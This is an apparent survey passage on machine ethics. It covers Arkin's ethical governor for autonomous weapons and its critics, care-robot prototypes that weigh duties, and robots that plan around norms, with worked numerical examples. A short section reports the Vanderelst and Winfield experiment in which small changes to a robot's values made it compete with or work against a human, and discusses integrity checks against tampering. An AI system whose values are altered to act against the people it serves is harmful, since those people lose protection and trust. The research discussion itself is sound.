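The ethical governor relies on machines being able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and estimate how certain they are, which its designers called a major assumption. The robot's perception system is supposed to give each target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. Commanders set a threshold τ before the mission, and the robot may fire only if λ meets the threshold. If λ is too low, the robot could manoeuvre to get a better look.

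By 2012, Arkin and colleagues conceded that accurate identification was beyond existing technology in most situations. They still expected machines, with their better sensors and faster processing, to eventually outperform people.

As with Patriot's missile warnings, false alarms matter most when real targets are rare. If 1% of the people in a town are fighters, and the software classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly, half the people it labels fighters will be civilians. The governor would catch this only if λ reflected how few fighters there were. An error in λ also carries through every later step, because the governor has no independent way to check who the target is.

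### Noel Sharkey on distinction and proportionality

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to follow the rule of distinction. Their sensors cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, particularly insurgents. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could code, since the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. And robots lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. One of his examples is the Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars but cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

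He also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that do the least damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for this. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. If the best choice of bomb reduces the number of children killed at a school from 200 to 50, somebody still has to judge whether any military gain justifies 50 deaths, and he thinks this should be an accountable commander.

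The convoy test supports his distinction. The governor searched for a release position, but its designers had already decided how much civilian harm a convoy was worth and entered that in a table. Arkin could reply that human commanders also set limits in advance, and that a table at least makes them explicit. That works reasonably well for a planned strike on a known target, but less well if the target's value changes during the mission, for instance because the convoy has turned around and is going home.

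Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on perception software nobody has built. This seems true of the prototype, but he goes too far in saying that it has no inference engine, because it contains a logic interpreter that tests the constraints. He also cites the Defense Science Board, the committee that had examined the Patriot shootdowns. It warned in 2012 that treating robots as moral reasoners distracts from writing good rules of engagement.

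### Matthias on whose interests the governor serves

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the comparison with Watt's device. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, so the governor serves the owner's interest. An ethical governor is supposed to restrain the army that owns it, sometimes to the enemy's benefit. Matthias argues that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He adds that the design treats laws and rules of engagement as if they were moral rules, and leaves no room for conscience and dissent.

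In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias gives an example from the Kosovo rules of engagement quoted in Arkin's book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes any enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which on his reading would include civilian airliners. He concludes that such contradictory rules cannot guide a machine.

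This contradiction would probably not make the governor fail, because prohibitions always take priority over obligations. As long as the software recognised the aircraft as civilian, it would hold fire. The example is more troubling for anyone who thinks rules of engagement are a moral code in themselves.

The objection about conflicting interests is harder to answer. Matthias points out that the military writes the rules and keeps the code secret, so the people the governor is meant to protect cannot inspect it. He would want independent outsiders to write the code and the public to be able to read it. Arkin's team proposes reporting overrides to international authorities, which would help a little, but an army that disliked the reports could remove the reporting function.

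Arkin and colleagues hold that an autonomous weapon has a duty to refuse an unethical order. In the survey for Arkin's Army project, 59% of respondents thought such a robot should have the right to refuse, although the typical respondent was a young, technically minded American or Western European man. The governor can refuse orders that break its constraints. Matthias recalls soldiers who disobeyed orders under the Nazis, but the governor cannot do the same, because a regime that gives criminal orders would also write the governor's constraints.

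### Sparrow's mixed verdict

Sparrow also thinks the governor treats ethics too simply, as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that applying even the law of war requires understanding context. In some regions, men carry guns as a matter of honour. A disused tank may stand in a playground. An unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush, and a sinking warship may have the same radar profile as one that is ready to fight.

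Arkin answers that the machine does not need a complete moral theory. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep", because the rules are so explicit in many cases. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) leaves open whether robots could follow the law as well as soldiers do without all the moral faculties of a human being. His answer is reasonable for the cemetery rule but weaker for the sinking warship, because applying that explicit rule takes judgement.

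Arkin has also suggested that a human could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that this gives up much of the military advantage of autonomy, and that a machine that cannot make ethical judgements cannot tell when its judgement is unreliable. His first point is sound, but the second seems too strong, since a junior nurse can often recognise that a patient needs a doctor without knowing what the doctor should do. A weapon that alerted a human whenever λ was low would catch some of its errors, but not those it made when λ was high.

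Sparrow is more favourable to autonomous weapons in restricted settings. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and tanks, warships and aircraft have distinctive radar and infrared signatures. He thinks machines might identify targets more reliably than people do in these settings, but he expects the difficulties to remain profound in cities and against insurgents.

He also questions whether outperforming soldiers is the right standard. An officer who killed two civilians for every ten fighters could not excuse it by saying that others usually kill three. For Arkin, what matters is that fewer people die. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* agrees with Arkin on this but calls some of his architecture "already dated". Sparrow's own case against these weapons is that they fail to respect the enemy's humanity, which no governor could fix. A reply to Sparrow in the same journal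 argues that widely accepted weapons are no different in this respect.

### Adoption, and what better perception changes

No armed force appears to have adopted the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback". In a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he judged that such ethical software was probably a decade or two from use in battle. In related work he described, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used constraints to keep unmanned undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas, and his own laboratory reused the governor in healthcare. He has argued in Communications of the ACM for a moratorium on autonomous weapons instead of a ban, with gradual introduction once researchers have settled the open questions.

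Machine perception has improved greatly since 2012, when Noel Sharkey suspected that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years. By 2026, models that take in images as well as text can describe a funeral, an ambulance or a man with his hands up, so the governor's evidence could come from a camera and not just from a simulator. Sharkey's point about definitions has also lost some of its force, because these models learn what civilians look like from examples rather than from a definition in code.

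But a camera cannot capture everything the law depends on. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and which he is may depend on what he did yesterday. Enemies can also learn what the software detects and imitate it. And recognising the people near a target does not determine how many of their lives the target is worth, which was Sharkey's hard problem.

Better perception can also make this design's decisions harder to explain. Arkin's team kept machine learning out of the ethical modules, apart from changes that people could inspect, so that an operator could trace each refusal to a written rule. If a large learned model supplies the evidence, the operator can still read the rule but may be unable to find out why the model classified someone as a fighter instead of a farmer.

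The improvement is easiest to use at sea and in the air, where identification was already fairly reliable. An army can also get much of the same protection in those settings by limiting where and when the weapon operates. The governor can add more protection in a crowded city, where its evidence is least reliable.

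## Care-robot prototypes that weigh duties and consequences

Arkin's governor only has to permit or block an attack, but a care robot more often has to choose between several permissible actions, such as reminding a patient again, leaving her alone or calling a doctor. Since about 2010, researchers have built small prototypes that make such choices. A common test case is a patient who will not take her medicine.

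### A refused dose, in numbers

In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson describe a program they wrote for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao finds the patient, brings the medicine and reminds her to take it. If she doesn't, it can email an overseer, usually a doctor. As far as the Andersons knew, no earlier robot had used an ethical principle to decide what to do.

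The robot weighs three duties: to do good by helping the patient benefit from the drug, to prevent harm from missed doses, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom it treats as a competent adult. Each duty normally holds, but another can override it. Reminding the patient too often or reporting her too soon violates her autonomy.

A doctor gives the robot the time the dose is due, the maximum harm from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the maximum benefit of the drug, and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, and it recalculates as the hours pass. Its principle is to challenge the patient's refusal to take the drug whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

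Suppose a dose is due at noon and the patient refuses it. The scores below are invented to show the method. They run from −2 (a severe violation) to 2 (full satisfaction), and each set of three covers preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. The robot chooses a more intrusive action if it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm or at least 3 points higher on doing good. Otherwise, it chooses the less intrusive action.

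| Time | Leave her alone | Remind her | Email the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −2) | Leave her alone |
| 14:00 | (−1, −1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −2) | Remind her |
| 17:00 | (−2, −1, 2) | (−1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −2) | Email the doctor |

At 12:05 she is in no danger yet, so the robot accepts her refusal. By 14:00 a reminder scores 2 points higher than silence on preventing harm, so the robot reminds her. An email would intrude more without preventing more harm. She refuses again. By 17:00 another reminder is unlikely to work in time, and an email scores 2 points higher than a reminder on preventing harm.

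The robot compares duties one at a time rather than adding them up. Malle and colleagues, by contrast, would have a robot total its weighted violations. The Andersons say they proved formally that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact.

None of the doctor's figures covers the harm of taking the drug. A woman who refuses because the last dose made her faint has a good reason, but the robot can't take it into account. The email at least brings in someone who can ask her why she refused.

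### How GenEth learns a principle

The Andersons used a learning program to derive the robot's principle from cases in which people had already decided the right answer. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later program that does the same for any field in which ethicists can supply cases.

An ethicist describes two possible actions, names the features that matter, scores each action on them and says which action is better. GenEth stores the differences between the two sets of scores. It also stores the mirror image, with the worse action first, as something the principle must reject. The principle has the form

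p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions, Δdᵢ is how much better a₁ does on duty i, and each v is a minimum. In words, a₁ is preferable if it meets every minimum in at least one of the clauses in brackets. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every case passes, then raises them until it rejects all the mirror images. If that also shuts out a genuine case, it adds another clause.

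The published example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. The two actions differ only on autonomy, by 2 points, and GenEth derives the rule "Δautonomy ≥ −1". In the next case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over lowers autonomy by 2 points, which the rule does not allow, but adds 2 points for staying in lane. GenEth therefore changes the rule to "Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or Δlane ≥ 1".

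If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or score the cases more finely. This check seems useful even without a robot, because it makes people say exactly why they treat two cases differently.

A principle learned from a few cases can still go wrong. Six driving cases produced a principle with five clauses, and under one of them, whichever action better keeps the car in its lane is preferable, whatever else happens. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, that clause supports forcing the car back, while the clause on preventing harm supports letting the driver swerve, so the principle supports both. The Andersons expected more cases to refine it, and one about a swerve would probably fix this fault. But somebody has to think of that case first, and anyone writing a list of rules faces the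 same difficulty.

To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%.

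About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. Agreement on those mostly shows that other ethicists share the judgements that went into the system. The remaining questions are a better test, but there were only about 11. The Andersons think they could raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly at the relevant features. That would probably work, but partly because the new wording would tell the ethicists which features to consider.

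The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons reply that people are less likely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree. But a robot that keeps reminding a competent woman who has said no is acting rather like a health worker who tries again. An earlier program by the Andersons advised nurses on whether to try again, and Nallur (2020) notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that nobody tested it with users in practice.

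### A referee for patient and caregiver

Arkin's laboratory adapted its governor to mediate between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. People with Parkinson's often lose control of their facial muscles, so a patient who is frightened or amused may look blank. Caregivers then misread the patient, and the relationship can suffer. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe a robot that watches the two together and intervenes when either person's dignity is at risk.

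The new governor has six rules, each of which triggers a remark and a gesture.

| Problem | How the robot detects it | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Patient yells | Voice stays well above the patient's own average | "Let's calm down now." |
| Patient swears | Too many foul words | As above |
| Patient interrupts | Speech overlaps the caregiver's and is not just "uh-huh" | As above |
| Patient withdraws | Silence lasts too long | Ask if the patient feels bad, or tell a joke |
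| Patient leaves early | Seat sensor detects nobody for too long | Ask the patient to come back |
| Someone is at risk | Situation matches a known danger, such as one in the patient's records | Ask both people to stop |

If several rules apply, safety comes first. The robot makes only one remark at a time, but it can add a gesture from a lower-priority rule if its arms and head are free. It also records which interventions have just failed, so it does not keep repeating them.

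Five of the six rules concern only the patient. A caregiver who talks about the patient as if he were not in the room breaks none of them, although the project set out to solve the problem of how caregivers react to a patient's blank face. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the robot would respond if either person yelled or started to leave, so the team may have widened the rules later. The project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a companion module for subtler problems, which compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy and responds with body language when the empathy falls short. Arkin said the hard part was recognising a loss of dignity.

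The rules against yelling, swearing and interrupting also draw on odd sources for this purpose, a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse and general advice about anger. People with Parkinson's often speak softly because of the disease, so the robot could mistake a symptom for a sign that the patient is withdrawn. The robot also treats staying in a therapy session as the patient's obligation, although a competent adult is normally free to leave.

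An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the first version. The expert wanted safety to outrank everything else, the patient's medical history to count for more, and the robot to stop making remarks that blamed patients. The team revised the rules accordingly, then put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed staged scenes. They showed the films to people aged 60 or older and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. Winfield and colleagues list four scenes: a patient yells, falls silent, gets up to leave, or is about to take a medicine recorded as having caused a reaction.

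According to the project's page, the robot intervened at the right time and in the right manner in simulated scenes, and the interviews gave the team ideas for improving the rules. These results are evidence about the software and viewers' opinions, but they do not show that a patient in a real quarrel would feel more respected after a robot joined in. In early 2017, Arkin said that tests with Parkinson's patients were still to come. Pettinati and Arkin later described a model that picks an intervention for the most pressing problem in the relationship.

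In 2015 the team thought slight changes in wording were too hard for a machine to detect. Language models can now often recognise a condescending remark, so a new version could plausibly monitor the caregiver as closely as the patient.

### Simulating what happens next

Alan Winfield and his collaborators at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took another approach, a "consequence engine". Before acting, the robot runs each option through an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, scores the results and picks the best. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain that the simulation also covers where people are likely to go. The robot can therefore detect when doing nothing would allow harm, for example by failing to intercept someone heading for danger. The score combines how close people and the robot each come to danger with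 how close the robot gets to its goal.

Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried this in 2014 with e-pucks, wheeled robots a few centimetres across, some of which stood in for people. When one "person" headed for a part of the floor that represented a hole, the robot moved to intercept it. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot hesitated for so long in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in. In the other 19, it saved at least one.

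The dithering probably arose because the engine kept redoing its comparison from scratch. As the two "people" moved, the better rescue could switch back and forth between them. The robot's values were fine, since saving either one was better than saving neither, but it failed at acting on the result, which is one of the five steps in preventing a harm. A simple rule to stick with the first choice unless something important changed would probably have saved more of the "people".

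Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two Naos, one of which played a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The robot knew, and about once a second it considered five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It worked out where the "human" was going from the direction of her walk, then scored where she would end up:

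q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is her final distance from the wrong button. The value of q is about 0.08 if she ends up at that button and about 0.92 if she ends up half a metre away. The ethical software overrode the robot's current behaviour only if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. The robot waved its arms and pointed to the right button when she headed for the wrong one, but did not intervene if she was already heading for the right one.

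Prediction was much easier in the experiment than it would be in a nursing home. Cameras above the arena tracked both robots 30 times a second, and the simulation assumed that the "human" would always go where the robot pointed, which a resident with dementia might not do. Dennis and Fisher also note that simulating movement can predict collisions and falls but cannot establish the risks to someone's free will. The engine therefore seems better suited to helping a resident who is walking towards a wet floor than one who is refusing her tablets.

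### The same machinery turned to harm

Vanderelst and Winfield meant the experiment mainly as a warning. A small change to how the robot valued outcomes made it compete with the "human", and another made it work against her. To help people, a robot needs to predict what they will do and have information about what they want, and someone with bad intentions can use the same information to exploit them. Harmful changes to a robot's values can also be accidental, and Nallur warns that even a typing error in the values of a related robot could reverse its priorities.

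As one safeguard, they discuss having the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. It might still be useful in a hospital, where a faulty update is probably a more common danger than sabotage. However, a robot that shuts down because the network has failed could leave a patient without help.

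They conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse, that robots need binding regulation, and that people must always remain responsible for what robots do. Product liability law already covers part of this. They also say that, without regulation, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. Their experiment can't show this, because a company could build a manipulative robot without starting from an ethical one. Many ordinary robots and advertising systems already predict what people will do. The experiment does show that an inspector would have to check whose interests a robot's scores serve, because a robot that predicts people's behavior well may still act against their interests.

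### A care robot with an adjustable character

The Andersons' robot applies the same principle to everyone. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, argue that people's expectations vary too much from place to place for this to work, and they give their own robot a character that its operators can adjust.

They tested the idea in a simulated home for an elderly resident, using a version of the refused-dose case. The resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report her to a care worker at once, remind her again, or just record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reads several times a week.

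The robot has two fixed rules. It may not disobey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The software also estimates how each option affects her wellbeing and autonomy. Reporting her at once counts as reducing her autonomy as much as disobeying her, while recording the missed dose counts as respecting her choice. Further reminders help her wellbeing but become more intrusive. Her expected wellbeing falls as she misses more doses, and faster if the medicine is important.

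The robot can break a rule if expert opinion supports doing so and breaking the rule fits the robot's character. For expert opinion, the software looks up the most similar cases in a collection judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. The robot's character consists of three settings: the weight it gives to autonomy, the weight it gives to wellbeing and the level of risk it accepts. Raising the autonomy setting makes it easier for the robot to break the reporting rule and only record the missed dose.

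Like GenEth, this design relies on experts' verdicts, but it keeps the individual cases instead of deriving a principle from them. It can therefore show a care worker which past cases led to a decision. But the software always finds nearest cases, even if none is much like the present one, and the collection reflects a single practitioner's views.

The settings make explicit a choice that other designs hide in their scores. Someone still has to make that choice, and the resident, her daughter and the care home's manager may all want different settings. A short-staffed home might prefer a robot that rarely calls anyone, and could describe this as respect for autonomy. Ramanayake and Nallur asked ethicists to assess the simulated robot's responses for shortcomings. This is a sensible check on the robot's behaviour, but it does not determine who should control the settings.

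### What a handful of scripted cases can prove

Dennis and Fisher observe that systems of this kind either use very simple perception or are given the facts. The Bristol robot was told which button was correct. The simulated care robot could detect "with good accuracy" whether the resident had taken her medicine. A real resident might hide the tablet under her tongue. If the robot wrongly concluded that she had swallowed it, it would treat the matter as settled without using its duties or character to decide what to do.

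A successful demonstration shows that a machine can turn a given set of facts and values into the action its designers intended. This was worth showing because some people had argued that ethics cannot be computed. Winfield and colleagues quote a moral philosopher who said that such a robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", but who did not think this amounted to choosing the right action all things considered.

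A few runs give very little evidence of how often a robot would fail. Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each situation. If a robot succeeds three times out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and these would have to resemble the situations the robot would meet on a ward rather than repeat the same button game.

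Nallur reports that researchers commonly test a system with an ethical dilemma, and several groups have used versions of the medication dilemma. A robot built around that dilemma would be expected to handle it, so a better test would use situations chosen by people other than its designers.

### Robots with real patients

Some recent trials have involved real patients or older people, but they studied the experience of living with a robot more than the robot's ethical reasoning. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family caregivers met a humanoid Pepper robot set up for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all interviewees thought such a robot could be a valuable companion for lonely older people, but many worried that it would talk down to them. A robot that tells a patient to calm down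 carries the same risk. The team also proposes software, not tested in the pilot, that would weigh a person's character, actions and likely consequences, for example to decide when to dispense medicine that nobody has asked for.

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026), in *Relational autonomy with robots*, studied a feeding robot called Nyam at a public hospital in Barcelona that specialises in geriatric and palliative care. Nine patients who could barely move their arms each used it for five yoghurt snacks. Three patients started each spoonful with a button, three by looking at the robot, and three used a version that also spoke. A magnet held the spoon so that it would come off in a collision, and the arm stopped if it met too much force.

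The robot could do little by itself, but patients reported greater wellbeing and a stronger sense of autonomy. Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to how the robot fitted in with the nurses, relatives and routines around the patient, and to how easily caregivers could adjust it. The Andersons' program treats autonomy as a score that the robot lowers by interfering. A designer who counted only interference would have missed the autonomy that the Barcelona patients seem to have gained from a machine that fed them.

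The study was small. A roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant attended every meal, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. Two of the researchers had helped design the robot. The study excluded patients with dementia or delirium, whose refusals are probably the hardest for a robot or a nurse to interpret.

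## Simulated robots that plan around norms

A care robot deciding whether to repeat a reminder makes one choice at a time, but a delivery robot makes dozens of moves on each trip, so a norm such as keeping clear of emergencies has to shape its whole route. Researchers have mostly tried this kind of planning in simulation.

### Estimating who is sickest

*Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) presents SafeDQN, a navigation system for a robot that brings supplies to emergency staff. The simulated department is a grid of cells, and the robot moves up, down, left or right. It should stay away from high-acuity patients so that it doesn't interrupt the people treating them.

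The robot estimates acuity from video. Emergency staff had told the researchers that the sickest patients usually have more people around them, and the researchers assumed that those people also move faster. The acuity score is

AS = v × P / (1 + T)

where v is the average motion in a video clip, P is the largest number of people visible in it, and T is the number of patients in the department. Suppose there are ten patients, and take some invented speeds. Six people moving at 0.8 give a score of 0.8 × 6 / 11, or about 0.44. Two people moving at 0.3 give about 0.05.

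T is the same for every patient at a given moment, so it cannot change who ranks as sickest, but it lowers every score as the department fills up. With 30 patients, the same six people would score only 0.15, so a robot with a fixed threshold for "high acuity" would become less careful at the busiest times. Taylor and colleagues say that each department would need to tune the threshold, partly so that the robot can still find a path through the department.

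Some very sick patients would also get a low score. For example, a man having an unnoticed stroke would be lying alone, and a team doing delicate work may hardly move.

The study could not show how often this happens. Its 689 clips came from YouTube, mostly from documentaries and reality shows. Software counted the people in each clip, and the researchers used the count, without any diagnosis or triage category, to label 550 clips as low acuity and 139 as high. The study therefore tests whether a robot can avoid crowds, but not whether the crowds are around the sickest patients.

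### The price of a detour

SafeDQN learns by trial and error, collecting these rewards and penalties:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| An ordinary step | −0.04 |
| Passing a low-acuity patient | −0.15 |
| Passing a high-acuity patient | −0.30 |
| Returning to a cell | −0.25 |
| Entering the area of a patient room | −0.75 |

The penalty for passing a patient replaces the ordinary −0.04 for that step. Passing a high-acuity patient therefore lowers the robot's total reward by 0.26 more than an ordinary step does, and each extra step of a detour lowers it by 0.04. Ignoring discounting (the algorithm gives later rewards slightly less weight), 0.26 / 0.04 = 6.5, so the robot will take at most six extra steps to avoid one high-acuity patient. If the detour adds eight steps, it lowers the total reward by 0.32, and the robot does better by going past the patient. For a low-acuity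 patient, the limit is two extra steps.

The norm in SafeDQN is therefore a penalty that can be outweighed, whereas Arkin's governor treats its norms as prohibitions. A penalty can be sensible, since a robot that could never pass an emergency might never get blood to someone who is bleeding. But this penalty is the same whatever the robot is carrying, so a robot with a load of blankets would still pass a resuscitation to save eight steps.

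A larger penalty would come closer to a prohibition. With a penalty of −10, the robot would go up to 248 steps out of its way. But if the only corridor led past the emergency, it would still go through, because it can't wait or ask a nurse.

### Results on four maps

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with A* and Dijkstra, two standard methods for finding the shortest path, which take no account of patients. They placed five high-acuity and five low-acuity clips at random on each map and ran each method 100 times, using two ways of measuring motion. "Flow" measures how the whole image shifts, and "points" tracks distinctive points in it. These are the averages per trip:

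| Map and motion measure | Steps: A* | Steps: Dijkstra | Steps: SafeDQN | High-acuity patients passed: A* | Dijkstra | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, flow | 12.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, points | 11.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2, flow | 11.2 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2, points | 11.9 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, flow | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
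| 3, points | 11.7 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4, flow | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4, points | 10.7 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Across all eight settings, SafeDQN passed about 0.06 high-acuity patients per trip, compared with 0.19 for A* and 0.28 for Dijkstra. About 70% of that advantage comes from the last row. SafeDQN also passed roughly twice as many low-acuity patients as A*, a trade-off that its penalties encourage.

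The university's news release, Patringenaru's *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms* (2021), claimed that SafeDQN found the safest and most efficient paths "in all cases". That is wrong for the second map with flow, where SafeDQN took about five more steps than either competing method and A* passed no high-acuity patients.

In six of the eight settings, SafeDQN's average route was shorter than those of both other methods, even though no route can be shorter than the shortest path. So the methods probably did not all make the same journeys, which weakens the comparison.

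The team's later slides, *Social Navigation in the Emergency Department*, compare routes for single trips. In one example, all three routes are 22 steps long, but A* passes three high-acuity patients, Dijkstra passes two, and SafeDQN passes three low-acuity patients. A grid often has many equally short routes, so a robot can often follow this norm without taking a longer one.

### Waiting for a physical trial

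SafeDQN's network takes the robot's position as its input, and the simulated patients never move. If a new emergency began in a corridor, the robot would apparently have to retrain to avoid it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that using cameras in a real department would raise problems with blocked views and patients' privacy.

Laurel Riek, who led the research, told Tech Briefs that her team planned a test in a medical training centre in the summer of 2021 (*Navigation System Guides Robot Through Busiest Hospital Areas*). No results seem to have appeared. Taylor's doctoral thesis, *Human-Robot Teaming in Safety-Critical Environments*, reports only the simulation. Her later work on physical robots for emergency rooms concerns a different machine, the robotic cart of emergency supplies described in *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025).

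Other projects are closer to real-world use. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) gives a bedside robot called MARRtina a planner that treats people as more than obstacles, and its developers intend to deploy it in a real hospital. *G2-Nav* (2026) describes a system that has already run on a physical robot, though not in a hospital. A model that takes in images and text assesses the people and spaces around the robot, and the software turns those assessments into a map of penalties for the route planner. Because the model is slow, a separate, faster process checks for danger. A system like this could in principle recognise a resuscitation by what people are doing, which would be a better guide than counting them, but it would still represent the norm as a penalty on the map.

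### A planner for norms that conflict

SafeDQN has one norm about patients, and its designers set the penalty for breaking it in advance. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) deals with several norms at once, in a world where actions have uncertain results. Its robot is a simulated vacuum cleaner, but it came from the same US Navy-funded project as the robot medic.

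The norms are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "at some point", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". For example, "Always keep the rooms clean" is written as G roomsClean. With "until", a norm can require the robot to stay silent until a person has finished a phone call.

Conflicts between norms cause problems for purely logical systems because, in standard logics of obligation, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. A planner that simply maximises the chance of keeping every norm also fails if that chance is zero for every plan, because it then rates all plans equally.

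Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend norms but penalize each suspension. The software turns each norm's formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the robot is complying. At every step, the planner chooses an action and which norms, if any, to suspend. Suspending a norm with weight w at step t adds a penalty of γᵗw, where γ is a discount factor of 0.99. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

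The vacuum cleaner's norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt people who are talking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let people get injured (40,000). Even the first norm is impossible to keep all the time, because a person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot works out that it should suspend cleaning now and then to recharge. The other scenarios involve real conflicts:

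| Situation | Cost of each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but will dry up | Wait three steps: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn anyone | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum, despite the damage |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone | Interrupt, then leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupt |

These choices seem reasonable, but the last one depends on the discount factor, γ. After warning the person, the robot never cleans up the glass. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted penalty for neglecting its cleaning duty for ever is only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, half the penalty for one step of damage. If γ were 0.999, the total would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

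A weight of 40,000 on injury does not prohibit it either. Since one step of damage to itself has a weight of 200, the robot would accept up to a 1 in 200 chance (200 / 40,000) of injuring someone to avoid that damage. A hospital would probably set different weights, but it would still have to choose some ratio.

### The robot medic in numbers

The same method can be applied to the robot medic, who must choose between a wounded Marine and an urgent delivery. All the weights and probabilities here are invented. Let each minute of late delivery cost 1, each minute of causing pain cost 2 and each preventable death cost 1,000. Treating the Marine takes ten minutes. He has a 30% chance of dying if the robot leaves him and a 10% chance if it calls a human medic, and treatment removes the risk. A ten-minute delay adds a 5% risk that someone at the field hospital dies. Ignoring discounting, the expected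 costs are:

| Option | Late delivery | Pain | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 | 300 |
| Call a medic and drive on | 0 | 0 | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 100 |
| Stop and treat him | 10 | 20 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 80 |

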